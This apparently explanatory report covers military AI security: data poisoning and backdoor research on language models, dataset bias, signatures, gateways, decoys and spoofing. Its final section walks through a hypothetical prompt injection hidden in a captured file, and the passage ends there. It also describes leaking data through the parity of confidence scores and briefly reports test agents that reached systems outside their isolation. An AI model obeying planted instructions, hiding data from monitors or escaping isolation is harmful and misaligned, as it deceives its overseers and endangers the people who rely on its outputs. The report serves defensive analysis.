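Tampering with public training data can be cheap. The main official source is *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Some large picture collections are lists of web addresses, and when the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and replace the picture. The NSA puts the cost of buying enough addresses for effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many cases, and at as little as $60 for one collection. Wikipedia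 publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so someone can make false edits just before a copy is made and have them preserved before other editors remove them. Analysts estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. These figures describe what is possible, and the guidance reports no case of anyone poisoning a military model.

### How many documents it takes

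Earlier research on poisoning during pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that text. This made large models seem safer, because they train on so much text that no one could plausibly plant even a tenth of a percent of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the percentage.

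The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable settings). They used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of training text per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce harmless gibberish after the trigger. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

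The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size showed rises above 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest. The same number may have worked at every size because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the dilution.

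Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Another experiment poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. The trigger made a version of Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Without the trigger, the model still refused such requests and scored about as well on standard ability tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data, which shows that ordinary tests can miss a backdoor.

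Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that companies apply before release, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. They also tried only a narrow set of behaviours, and more complex ones may need more examples. In its summary of the work, Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models, and that getting documents into the training set was already harder for attackers than writing enough of them.

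Making a model produce gibberish would be of little use to an attacker, because any intelligence officer would notice and stop using the tool. A summary that silently omitted one enemy brigade would be far more useful, but none of these experiments tried to teach a model to do anything like that. They also did not test image detectors, so the figure of 250 should not be assumed to apply to images. Even so, a tiny percentage of bad data should not be taken as a sign that either kind of model is safe.

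Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is a fair argument for a company that trains its own models, but a weaker one for an armed force that receives a finished model and never sees the training text. Tools for inspecting the model are also immature. In February 2026 DARPA gave the defence company BAE Systems $3.9 million under its SABER programme to develop ways of assessing ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), DARPA officials warned that there was no way to assess deployed military AI for such vulnerabilities. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that deployed systems have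 not been poisoned.

### Gaps and assumptions that nobody planted

Most bad training data arises without sabotage. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, point out that experts use "bias" in two senses. In the neutral sense, a model is biased if it performs better in some conditions than in others. A self-driving car trained in London, for example, will drive best there. In the other sense, bias is unfair treatment of a group of people. The two may need different remedies, because more varied pictures may fix a detector that works best in summer but may not fix unfairness that accurate data reflects.

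Gaps in the data are the simplest problem. A dataset may have thousands of pictures of one army's older trucks and none of the model that entered service last year. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of software that identifies protected buildings after learning mainly from Western architecture. It may recognise a church with a steeple but miss a place of worship that looks different. Software that estimates civilian harm may treat the male body as standard, or fail to account for people in wheelchairs. A later blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), lists age, class, language and culture as likely sources of bias, alongside race and gender, which policy debates usually cover.

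Labels can reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote them. Labellers often can't confirm from a picture that someone is a fighter, as they could confirm that a vehicle is a truck, so they rely on indirect signs such as age, sex or location. Suppose analysts label 300 people in drone video as fighters because they are young men carrying long objects, but 60 of them are farmers with tools. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will be wrong about a fifth of the people it identifies as fighters. It will still score 100% in testing if the same analysts labelled the test pictures.

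Even correct records can mislead if a force searched some places more than others. For example, two valleys might each hide ten weapons caches. A force flies drone patrols over the northern valley for 40 hours and the southern one for 10. It finds eight caches in the north and two in the south. A model trained on these records will rate the north four times as dangerous. If commanders then send more patrols north, the next batch of data will seem to confirm the rating. Blanchard and Bruun describe this kind of skew in records of past targets.

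The SIPRI paper is based on published literature and interviews, and its military examples are possible failures rather than measured ones. It describes the humanitarian effects of biased military AI as relatively underexplored. The mechanisms are still credible because most have well-documented civilian equivalents, such as face-recognition systems that were less accurate for people with darker skin.

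### The same crisis in three regions

Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether a language model's military choices change with the region. He used three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in a simulated air conflict. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on dual-use targets such as railway stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The countries had no real names, and the scenario stayed the same except for its setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each model played each setting ten times, for a total of 90 runs.

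| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | about two thirds | about one third | about one sixth |
| Civilian strikes per run, average | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run, average | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Each run allowed up to 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 aimed at civilian targets in only about 1.4% of its possible choices. But deliberately attacking a refugee camp is illegal, however rarely it happens. Choices also grew more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll based on three past attacks of the same kind, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

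The region made much less difference than the model. Drinkall found no significant regional effect on civilian strikes, but some on dual-use strikes. Gemini 2.5 chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56% more in Eastern Europe. Llama 3.1 chose 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed a similar difference, but it was no longer significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

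With ten runs per model and region, the test could easily have missed moderate differences, so it doesn't show that the models treat regions alike. Training text may have led the models to respond differently to each region, but Drinkall looked only at what they chose, so the test can't identify the cause of any difference. He also acknowledges that he had no human players for comparison, and that a list on which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression. The three models are now old, and none was adapted for military use. The method of changing one detail, repeating the run many times and counting the results is still useful.

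### When targets become rare

A detector can also become far less useful in a new place, even if it recognises objects as well as before. For example, a detector might find 95% of real targets and wrongly flag 2% of other objects. Its developers test it on a front line where 1 object in 10 is a target, but the force then uses it over a city where only 1 in 1,000 is.

| | Front line | City |
|---|---|---|
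| Objects examined | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Real targets | 10,000 | 100 |
| Real targets flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Other objects flagged | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 4.5% |

If p is the share of objects that are targets, the share of flags that are right is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

Once targets make up less than about 2% of objects, most flags are wrong. For 84% of flags over the city to be correct again, the detector would have to flag only about 1 harmless object in 5,500 instead of 1 in 50. Raising the score required for a flag would reduce false flags, but the detector would also miss more real targets.

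Snow would add a different kind of shift by changing how objects look. If the detector then finds 60% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects, the share of flags that are correct falls to 57% on the front line and 1.2% over the city. Training on more pictures of snow should help with the changed appearance. Targets would still be rare in the city, so the force would need to set a different threshold there, use a second source of evidence, or decide not to use the detector.

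The NSA calls such changes data drift and treats them as normal. One of its examples is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. Its rule of thumb is that gradual changes suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest that someone is trying to compromise the model. This rule suits war badly, though it may work for a company with steady customers. Snow can fall overnight and a brigade can move to another country in a week, so an abrupt change may be innocent. The rule also doesn't help against a backdoor, which produces no change until the enemy uses the trigger.

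### Where the two defences fall short

A secure channel protects data only from the moment it enters. Engineers can hash a file, producing a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign the hash so that others can confirm who vouched for it. If the contractor's delivery already contains the orange squares, these checks will confirm that all 200 arrived unaltered, and a closed network will then preserve them. The usefulness of hashes and signatures depends on how the bad data got in.

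| How the data went wrong | Would a hash or signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone bought a lapsed web address and replaced the pictures | Yes, if the collector recorded hashes of the originals |
| Someone edited Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy | No, because the hash covers the edited page |
| Someone posted new pages that a program later collected from the web | No, because there is no trusted earlier version |
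| A dishonest labeller supplied false labels | No, because his signature is valid |
| An intruder altered the stored dataset | Yes, if the intruder could not also replace the signed record |
| Nobody photographed trucks in snow | No |

Isolating a model on a closed network can worsen the problem of unrepresentative data. If new images take months to pass the network's entry checks, the model will keep relying on outdated images of the war.

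A supervisor who watches the outputs can miss a fault that lies in the pattern, because each output can look reasonable by itself. One proposed strike on a railway station in Eastern Europe does not show that the model proposes such strikes 48% more often there. Suppose a detector is wrong about 4% of vehicles in one province and 8% in another. An analyst who checks 50 from each would expect two mistakes and four, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 from each, the expected numbers are 40 and 80, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But analysts on different shifts may never combine their counts. A truck hidden from the detector is even harder to notice, because there is no output to question.

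Experts can do more about flawed training data before training than after it. Someone who knows the theatre may notice that every picture comes from July, or ask why the labellers treated a man with a spade as a fighter. But an expert from the same unit as the labellers may share their assumptions. The NSA also warns that subtle malicious edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect a model.

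### Records, tests and audits

Good provenance records make bad data easier to trace and remove. The NSA recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but cannot delete from without detection. Whoever changes a dataset signs the change, and even cropping a picture creates a new entry. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate and stops if the check fails. Once counter-intelligence officers caught the dishonest labeller, engineers could use such a ledger to find every picture he had handled and work out which models needed retraining, though it would not have exposed him on his first day.

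The NSA also advises buyers to ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products are free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier can honestly sign one for a model with an undiscovered backdoor. The certificate is most useful if it comes with a list of the data sources and evidence of how the supplier filtered them.

Because the data may have gaps, tests should report results separately for each region, season and type of equipment, since an average can hide a serious weakness. If a detector is right on 97% of 9,000 desert pictures and 60% of 1,000 forest pictures, its overall score is still 93.3%. The score also depends on how engineers divide the pictures between training and testing. Two frames taken a second apart on the same flight are nearly identical, so a model trained on one will probably do well on the other.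 The NSA recommends keeping training and test data free of overlap and removing near-duplicates. A stricter test would hold back a whole region from training to measure how well the detector works on unfamiliar ground. Some test labels should also come from people outside the original team, or from later evidence such as what troops found on the spot.

Audits across many cases can find patterns that a single supervisor can't see. The NSA suggests collecting the biased outputs that users observe and using them to guide further training and checks of the training data. A force could add tests like Drinkall's, in which auditors change only the place name, the season or the clothing in a case and count how often the recommendation changes. This is still human supervision, but done by a small team that uses statistics and has access to all the outputs.

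Measures against poisoning can conflict with measures against gaps in the data. The NSA recommends software that finds and removes statistically unusual examples before training. A truck with an orange square is unusual, but so is a truck in snow if the collection has only twelve of them. A careless filter would delete the pictures the model most needs. The NSA also suggests trusting a captioned picture from the web only if it appears on many sites, which would favour whatever people photograph most. An expert should therefore review the examples the filter flags, a task that suits human judgment better than approving thousands of outputs.

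Advice to add more clean data also needs care. The NSA suggests outnumbering the poisoned examples with clean ones, if there are only a few, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported experiments in which a few hundred poisoned documents worked about equally well however much clean text surrounded them. Training on clean data after the poisoning looks more promising, since it gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. But the rate varied with how the team had planted the backdoor, and they did not claim to understand why.

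Finding a backdoor already in a model remains a research problem. An armed force can search for triggers, or compare several models and investigate when one disagrees, but the comparison fails if all the models learned from the same poisoned web pages. The NSA accepts that filtering data at web scale can only be done on a best-effort basis, and advises organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now. A force can follow that advice for its own image collections, but not easily for language tools, because the companies that supply the underlying models trained them on the public web.

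## What a secure channel protects and what passes through it

A signature on a set of training pictures cannot reveal a label that was already false when someone signed the set. The same limit applies to the video, messages and updates that an AI tool receives during use. A secure channel for this traffic usually combines several devices, each of which checks only a narrow property of the data.

### Encryption

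The NSA advises organisations to encrypt AI data in storage, in transit and during processing. It calls AES-256, an encryption method with a 256-bit key, the de facto industry standard. An enemy who intercepts a drone's encrypted video cannot watch it, but may still detect the radio signal and work out roughly where it comes from.

Encryption alone does not always stop an enemy from changing the message. In one common type, the sender's software generates a secret stream of bits and flips each message bit wherever the matching secret bit is 1. The receiver generates the same stream and flips the same bits back. If the enemy flips a bit of the encrypted message in transit, the same bit will be flipped in the message the receiver decrypts.

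Computers commonly store the digit 1 as 00110001 and the digit 3 as 00110011, so a single flipped bit turns one into the other. Suppose every target report gives its east-west position at the same place in the message, in units of 10 metres. An enemy who knows the layout could change 4317 to 4337 and move the target 200 metres without having the key or being able to read the report. The receiver would decrypt the altered message normally. Modern systems therefore combine encryption with a check that exposes alterations.

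### Tags and signatures

One such check is the short tag that sender and receiver each compute with their shared key. Its formal name, in NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, a page from the US standards institute, is a message authentication code. If K is the key and m the message, the tag is

t = MAC(K, m)

An enemy without the key can only guess the tag t. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values, so at 1,000 guesses a second, getting one false message accepted would take an average of 25 days. A 128-bit tag has too many possible values for guessing to be practical.

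Sharing a key creates a different weakness, because anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If twelve vehicles share a key and the enemy captures one of their radios, he can send messages in the name of the other eleven until somebody changes the key. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone may have the matching public key:

s = Sign(private key, m)

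accept or reject = Verify(public key, m, s)

With digital signatures, an enemy who captures a receiver gets only the public key, which cannot produce signatures. An investigator can also use a signature to identify the private key that made it. This isn't possible with a shared-key tag, because either the sender or the receiver could have made it.

Signature verification uses only a public key, a message and a signature. It proves who sent the message, or strictly which key signed it, and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the message is true, because it does not check the message against what it describes, such as what is actually standing on a road.

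### Closed networks and one-way links

A closed network protects data by limiting what can connect to it. The strictest form is an air gap, a physical separation from every less trusted network. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019, last updated 2021) explains that data can cross an air gap only on removable media, such as a disk, or through a controlled gateway. The air gap itself does not check the data, so if a soldier carries in a disk of drone pictures, the network receives whatever is on the disk.

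The Directorate warns that passing a disk between two systems effectively removes the air gap between them, and notes public cases in which attackers and disloyal insiders used removable media to cross one. Routine maintenance also creates openings. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached outside systems, so a force has to keep checking that its own systems are isolated.

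A closed network helps keep an AI model secret. The successful outdoor patch tests relied on full knowledge of the detector. An enemy who cannot copy the model or send it thousands of trial pictures has to guess how it will respond. Secrecy offers less protection if the force adapted its detector from a public model, because the enemy can download the original and practise on it.

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. No software fault can reverse the flow, because the equipment for sending data back is missing. The diode controls only the direction of the data, so whatever enters at one end comes out unchanged at the other.

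What a diode protects depends on which way it points. If it carries drone video into a classified network, malicious software hidden in the video can still enter, but it cannot send secrets back along that link. If it carries results out, nobody can attack the classified network through it, but a disloyal insider could use it to leak files. Many tools need traffic in both directions, because a commander's decision has to reach units on less secret networks. The Directorate recommends a separate path for each direction, with its own filters. It warns that an attacker could still send malicious software in by one path to make secrets leave by the other.

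One-way links also lose data without the sender detecting it, because the receiver cannot report a missing packet or request it again. If a picture travels as 10,000 packets and the link loses one packet in 1,000, at least one will almost certainly be lost. Sending every packet three times reduces the chance of a missing packet to about 1 in 100,000, if the losses are independent, but uses three times the capacity.

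### Gateways that filter and rebuild files

A cross-domain solution is a gateway between networks with different security classifications. It inspects the data passing between them and lets through only what matches a rule. A drone picture might go through the following steps, most of which the Australian guide describes.

The gateway ends the incoming connection, so none of the original network traffic passes through it. It confirms that the sender is on its list, decrypts the file and checks that it is a permitted type. It then takes the file apart, discards anything that doesn't belong in a picture of that type, and builds a new file from what remains. It compares the new file with a template, which might require one image, one time and one position within the area of operations, and sends it through a diode. The gateway blocks any file that fails a step. For manual imports, the Australian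 Signals Directorate (2026) requires data that fails a security check to be quarantined until someone has reviewed it.

Rebuilding works even against previously unseen malicious code, because the gateway doesn't have to recognise the code to leave it out of the new file. The new file contains different data but is meant to show the same picture, so a gateway cannot remove a decoy or a printed patch that appears in the picture. Faint pixel changes might not survive the conversion, as a small change of size was enough to cancel a patch in the RAND team's digital check. An attacker who knew which conversion the gateway used could design changes that survive it.

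Rebuilding the file changes its bits, so it no longer matches the drone's original signature. The gateway therefore has to check that signature before rebuilding the file and sign the new version itself. Analysts inside the network then depend on the gateway to verify where the picture came from, which makes the gateway a valuable target.

The checks give less confidence as the data becomes more complicated. A template can require a position to be two numbers within a set range. For a written report, it can limit the length and the characters used, but it cannot establish whether a bridge the report mentions is still standing or whether a sentence contains an instruction aimed at a language model.

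The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions against relying on one device. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain security as a way to manage risk across the whole flow of data, not just an appliance between two networks "with the intention of eliminating risk". Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises the recommended design as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. For a picture, this is mainly confidence that the file is safe to open, and it does little to establish whether a launcher in the picture is real or a decoy.

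### A signed picture of a wooden launcher

Suppose an enemy unit builds a decoy launcher from plywood and parks it in a field, where a drone films it from 3,000 metres. The drone has a signing chip like the one described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Systems and methods for verification and authentication of remote sensing imagery*, a design filed in 2021. The chip connects directly to the image sensor and signs the picture before any other equipment on the drone can alter it. ONVIF, a standards body for the security-camera industry, has drafted a similar method for civilian video that ties a signature to the camera and to each frame.

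The drone encrypts the signed picture and transmits it. The ground station decrypts it, and the gateway checks the signature, rebuilds the file and signs the new version. On the classified network, the detector draws a box and reports a launcher with a score of 0.93. The analyst's screen shows a green tick and the word "verified". Every device has worked correctly, but the launcher is a plywood decoy, and the commander is about to fire a missile at it.

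A signed record attached to media cannot by itself show whether the content is "true", according to the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with Australian, Canadian and British partners. The record contains claims about the content and shows who signed them, so "verified" should not be read as "true". A screen that read "recorded by drone 14 at 10:02, unaltered since" would be more accurate than one with a green tick, and would leave the analyst to decide what the object is.

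Signing still removes some false pictures. In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures of launchers, 80 show real launchers, 10 show decoys and 10 are forgeries. Checking signatures removes the forgeries and raises the share of real launchers from 80% to 89%. If the enemy then stops forging and builds more decoys, until they make up 20% of signed pictures, the share falls back to 80%. The enemy has then had to spend more on decoys and less on computer experts, which may or may not justify the cost of the signing chips.

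A strict rule about signatures can also exclude the evidence that would expose the decoy. A farmer's phone picture, taken from 20 metres away, might show the grain of the wood, but it would have no military signature. The NSA advises against treating media as less trustworthy merely because it lacks a signed record. A force could let the farmer's picture in through the gateway with a warning that its origin is unknown. The enemy could send fake pictures by the same route, so the farmer's picture should count only as a reason to look again.

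### Five manipulations

The table shows what happens to five manipulations in a channel that combines encrypted and signed links, a closed network, a one-way import path and a gateway that rebuilds files.

| Manipulation | What the channel finds | Result | What else might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy radio sends a forged report of a launcher | No valid signature | Stopped, unless he has stolen a key | The supposed sender denies it |
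| False navigation signals shift the drone's position by 400 metres | A valid signature on a wrong position | Passes | Other navigation instruments; landmarks in the picture |
| A plywood launcher stands in the scene | A valid signature on a genuine picture | Passes | Radar, a thermal camera, a closer look |
| A model update contains a hidden response | An invalid signature if an intruder altered the file; a valid one if the supplier's own version was poisoned | Stopped in the first case, passes in the second | Tests before installation, though a rare trigger may escape them |
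| A trusted liaison officer sends a false report | A valid signature from an authorised person | Passes | A source with separate access to the facts |

The forged report is the only one of the five that a secure channel should stop as long as the keys are safe. It is also the easiest to send in bulk from a distance. Without authentication, one enemy transmitter could send a headquarters reports of hundreds of nonexistent launchers in an hour.

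An enemy can spoof a drone's navigation because the drone has to measure its own position. Its satellite-navigation receiver works out the distance to each satellite by timing a radio signal, and an error of a millionth of a second changes that distance by 300 metres. An enemy who transmits stronger, false signals can make the receiver calculate the wrong position. The drone then attaches that position to a genuine picture and signs both. Encrypted military navigation signals are much harder to forge, though an enemy may be able to record them and rebroadcast them with a delay. Drones also carry motion sensors, which measure how far they have travelled since the last good position and don't depend on radio. An altered position can do more harm than an altered picture, because the analyst sees a real launcher and no reason to doubt its location. Arif warns in The Forge that spoofed radars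 and other corrupted data could also lead to unintended escalation.

Model updates are difficult for a gateway to check. A gateway can rebuild a picture without changing its visible content, but a model is a list of perhaps billions of numbers, and no template can distinguish the harmful ones. Some model formats can also contain executable code. New Zealand's signals agency, the GCSB, requires agencies to block all executable files and active content from entering classified networks. Under such a rule, updates need a separate, approved route. The Australian Signals Directorate advises administrators to get updates from the most trusted network available and to confirm where they came from. This helps against an intruder, but not if the supplier was deceived earlier in the chain.

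The signature on the false report may do some harm by lending weight to a bad source. The officer may be disloyal, or may honestly repeat what an enemy agent told him. If the same agent also spoke to an officer in another unit, a decision-support system will receive two signed reports and may count them as independent confirmation. Provenance records can prevent this if each report names its original source. Protecting informants often requires leaving that name out, so the system may instead need a code that shows when two reports share a source without identifying it.

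### Restricting what comes out

The checks described so far apply to what enters the tool. A force can also limit what the tool can send, to whom, and with what effect. These limits work even if no one has noticed that the model has been fooled.

A fixed format might limit a detector's output to an object type from a list of twelve, a position, a time and a score. A manipulated model could still report a false launcher, but could not send a persuasive argument for destroying it at once. A fixed format also limits leaks. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people can hide data inside ordinary files in practically unlimited ways, so a gateway can only reduce how much gets out. If malicious software hides one bit in each detection by making the last digit of the score odd or even, it leaks 200 bits a day at 200 detections a day. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels could hide one bit in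 each of its 120,000 colour values, as much hidden data as 600 days of detections.

A fixed format loses context. For example, the message "Launcher, 0.62" omits that the object was half covered and that children were playing beside it. A force can add a field for nearby civilians, but its designers have to think of every important field beforehand, and anything they forget will not reach the commander by this route.

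Limiting who receives an AI system's output keeps a bad output from spreading. If a false summary goes to one analysis cell, that cell can correct it before three other headquarters copy it into their own reports. The NSA recommends classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input, so a summary of secret reports would also be secret. Australian rules for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems go further and call for a trusted person to review and authorise data before it leaves, mainly to prevent leaks. The Directorate says these reviewers must know the subject, and cautions that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, especially as the data becomes longer or more frequent. But narrow distribution can also exclude the one person who would recognise an error, such as a medical officer on another network who knows that a barn is an aid station.

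Keeping the tool's network separate from the weapons does the most to limit the damage a fooled model can cause. With a direct link, 40 false launchers could trigger 40 missile strikes, but separation means someone must first enter each target into a different system. If that person copies the targets across without checking them, the separation does little more than delay the strikes.

A gateway can also limit the rate of outputs. The Directorate recommends monitoring the volume and type of traffic and acting when it passes a threshold. Suppose a detector normally reports 30 launchers a day and the gateway holds every report after the sixtieth for review. An attack that produces 400 false reports would then put at most 60 of them in front of commanders. But a real offensive could cause a similar surge, and the gateway would then hold back genuine warnings when commanders most needed them.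 The limit would also miss an enemy who added only five false launchers a day, because the total would stay well below 60.

Logging limits damage after the first error. A useful log records the input, the model version, the output, the recipients and what they did in response. If engineers find on Friday that Monday's update was poisoned, they can list every recommendation the model has made since the update and warn the units that have not yet acted. The Directorate recommends that different people administer the gateway and its audit records, so that no single person can alter the traffic and hide the evidence. Because people cannot monitor a log continuously, it also recommends automatic alerts for unusual behaviour.

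All these measures limit the harm from false reports better than the harm from missed targets. If a patch hides a launcher, the detector produces no output to delay, limit or review. A log of the pictures in which the detector found nothing can help afterwards, but only if the force keeps the pictures and has a reason to look at them again.

### The costs of isolation

Delay matters most when targets move. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres during a 30-second check and 3.3 kilometres during a five-minute one. If staff carry disks across an air gap every 12 hours, new information waits six hours on average before anyone starts to check it. The tool may then combine live video with a list of hospitals that was correct yesterday. Checking signatures does not reveal that the list is old, because it is still authentic. Each record needs a visible date, and the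 software needs a rule for when to stop using that record.

Blocking data causes delays that senders may not know about. The Directorate advises against giving security feedback when a transfer fails, since an attacker could use it to learn how the filters work. An honest unit that sent a picture in the wrong format would get no explanation either. If part of the gateway breaks down, the normal safe response is to block everything, which gives an enemy a reason to cause breakdowns. The Directorate accepts that blocking everything may be wrong where availability matters most, and recommends an urgent alert and a backup route. Without a good backup, tired staff are likely to find their own, such as a personal phone.

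Security updates reach closed networks late for the same reason as other data. The NCSC, quoted by Assured (2025), found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and expected AI to shorten it further. On a network updated once a month, a flaw disclosed the day after an update stays open for about four weeks. Isolation makes the flaw harder to reach, so the danger is smaller than on the public internet. But malicious software that did get in would have many old flaws to exploit, and each extra delivery of updates is another chance for it to enter. The Directorate advises patching as soon as possible through a controlled process, which takes skilled people with security clearances. It expects a gateway to cost much more to run than other systems of similar size.

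A closed network also excludes most of the people who might find faults in the model. Independent researchers can buy a public detector's training pictures or print patches to test it, but they cannot do this with a classified one. A force can replace some of this scrutiny with a red team, a group authorised to attack the system to find its weaknesses. Such a team is small, and its members may share assumptions with the people who built the tool. Because secrecy about the model also hinders an enemy, the sensible compromise is to give more outside testers security clearance and access while keeping the model off the internet.

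The arrangement assumes that insiders and suppliers are reliable. Suppose 500 people have access to a network and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being bribed, coerced or deceived. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of them is compromised in a given year is about 39%. The Australian list of threats also includes users who release data by accident, administrators who misconfigure a gateway, and attackers who tamper with equipment during manufacture or delivery. Requiring two people to approve each change helps against one disloyal administrator, but less against a lie that convinces both.

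The Directorate's guide prescribes controls but does not report how often they stop attacks, so a force cannot use it to calculate how much risk remains. The force would have to measure that itself by sending test forgeries, altered updates and signed pictures of decoys through its own channel and counting how many get through.

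## Hostile text and language-model assistants on closed networks

A secure channel can carry a written report as easily as a picture of a plywood decoy launcher, and the report may contain sentences that a language-model assistant will treat as orders. The harm those sentences can do depends on what the assistant can change or send, and on which network.

### Assistants on military networks

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened its GenAI.mil platform to staff on 9 December 2025. The department's announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), named Google's Gemini for Government as the first of several models. Google Cloud (2025) described a service for unclassified work by 3 million civilian and military staff, authorised at Impact Level 5, the department's security grade for cloud systems that handle sensitive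 but unclassified information. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). By then, nine writers in one army corps had used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

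Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a Department of War press release from May 2026, reported 1.3 million users in the platform's first five months. By late September it had more than 2 million in a single week, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

The May release also announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their models on classified networks at levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Anthropic is not among the eight, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) links the deals to its contract dispute with the department over limits on military use.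 The department wants the models to combine data and support decisions in operations, but the agreements do not show that analysts can already use them.

The line between the two kinds of network may also move. Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, Military Times reported. But Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was considering GenAI.mil for higher classification levels, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. He also said that the platform had more than 100,000 custom agents, or assistants that staff have set up for particular jobs. The figure in the May release was hundreds of thousands. Neither figure comes with a description of what the agents can do, which would be more useful for security than the total.

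GenAI.mil already takes in text from strangers by design. Its version of Gemini checks answers against stored Google search results, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, and some service members have complained that this could corrupt the data they rely on.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. When an analyst asks an assistant to summarise a report, software joins the developer's rules, the analyst's request and the report into that sequence. Markers show where each part begins. The model has learned to take them into account, but nothing in its design forces it to. In prompt injection, the report contains a sentence phrased as an order, and the model may follow it.

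The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases that is possible when a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but a language model receives instructions and other text through the same input. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while safely applying them to another.

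An assistant that only writes text can mislead its user, and one with tools can also take actions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe how the second kind works in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The model either writes an answer or requests a tool, such as a search or an outgoing message. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the whole conversation goes back into the model as a single string. A hostile document that enters the conversation can therefore influence every later decision the model makes.

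### From an abandoned laptop to a classified network

Suppose an enemy headquarters withdraws and leaves a laptop behind. One file on it is a genuine supply report, to which a staff officer has added a request for any software that reads it to change the recorded position of an ammunition depot. The request is in tiny white letters, so a person who opens the file sees only a blank space.

The troops who find the laptop pass it to a team that copies the files, extracts the text and signs the batch. The gateway to the classified network rebuilds the file and lets it in. The conversion removes the white font colour but keeps the words. Two weeks later an analyst asks an assistant what is known about the depot. Its search tool finds the report, and the paragraph enters the model's input.

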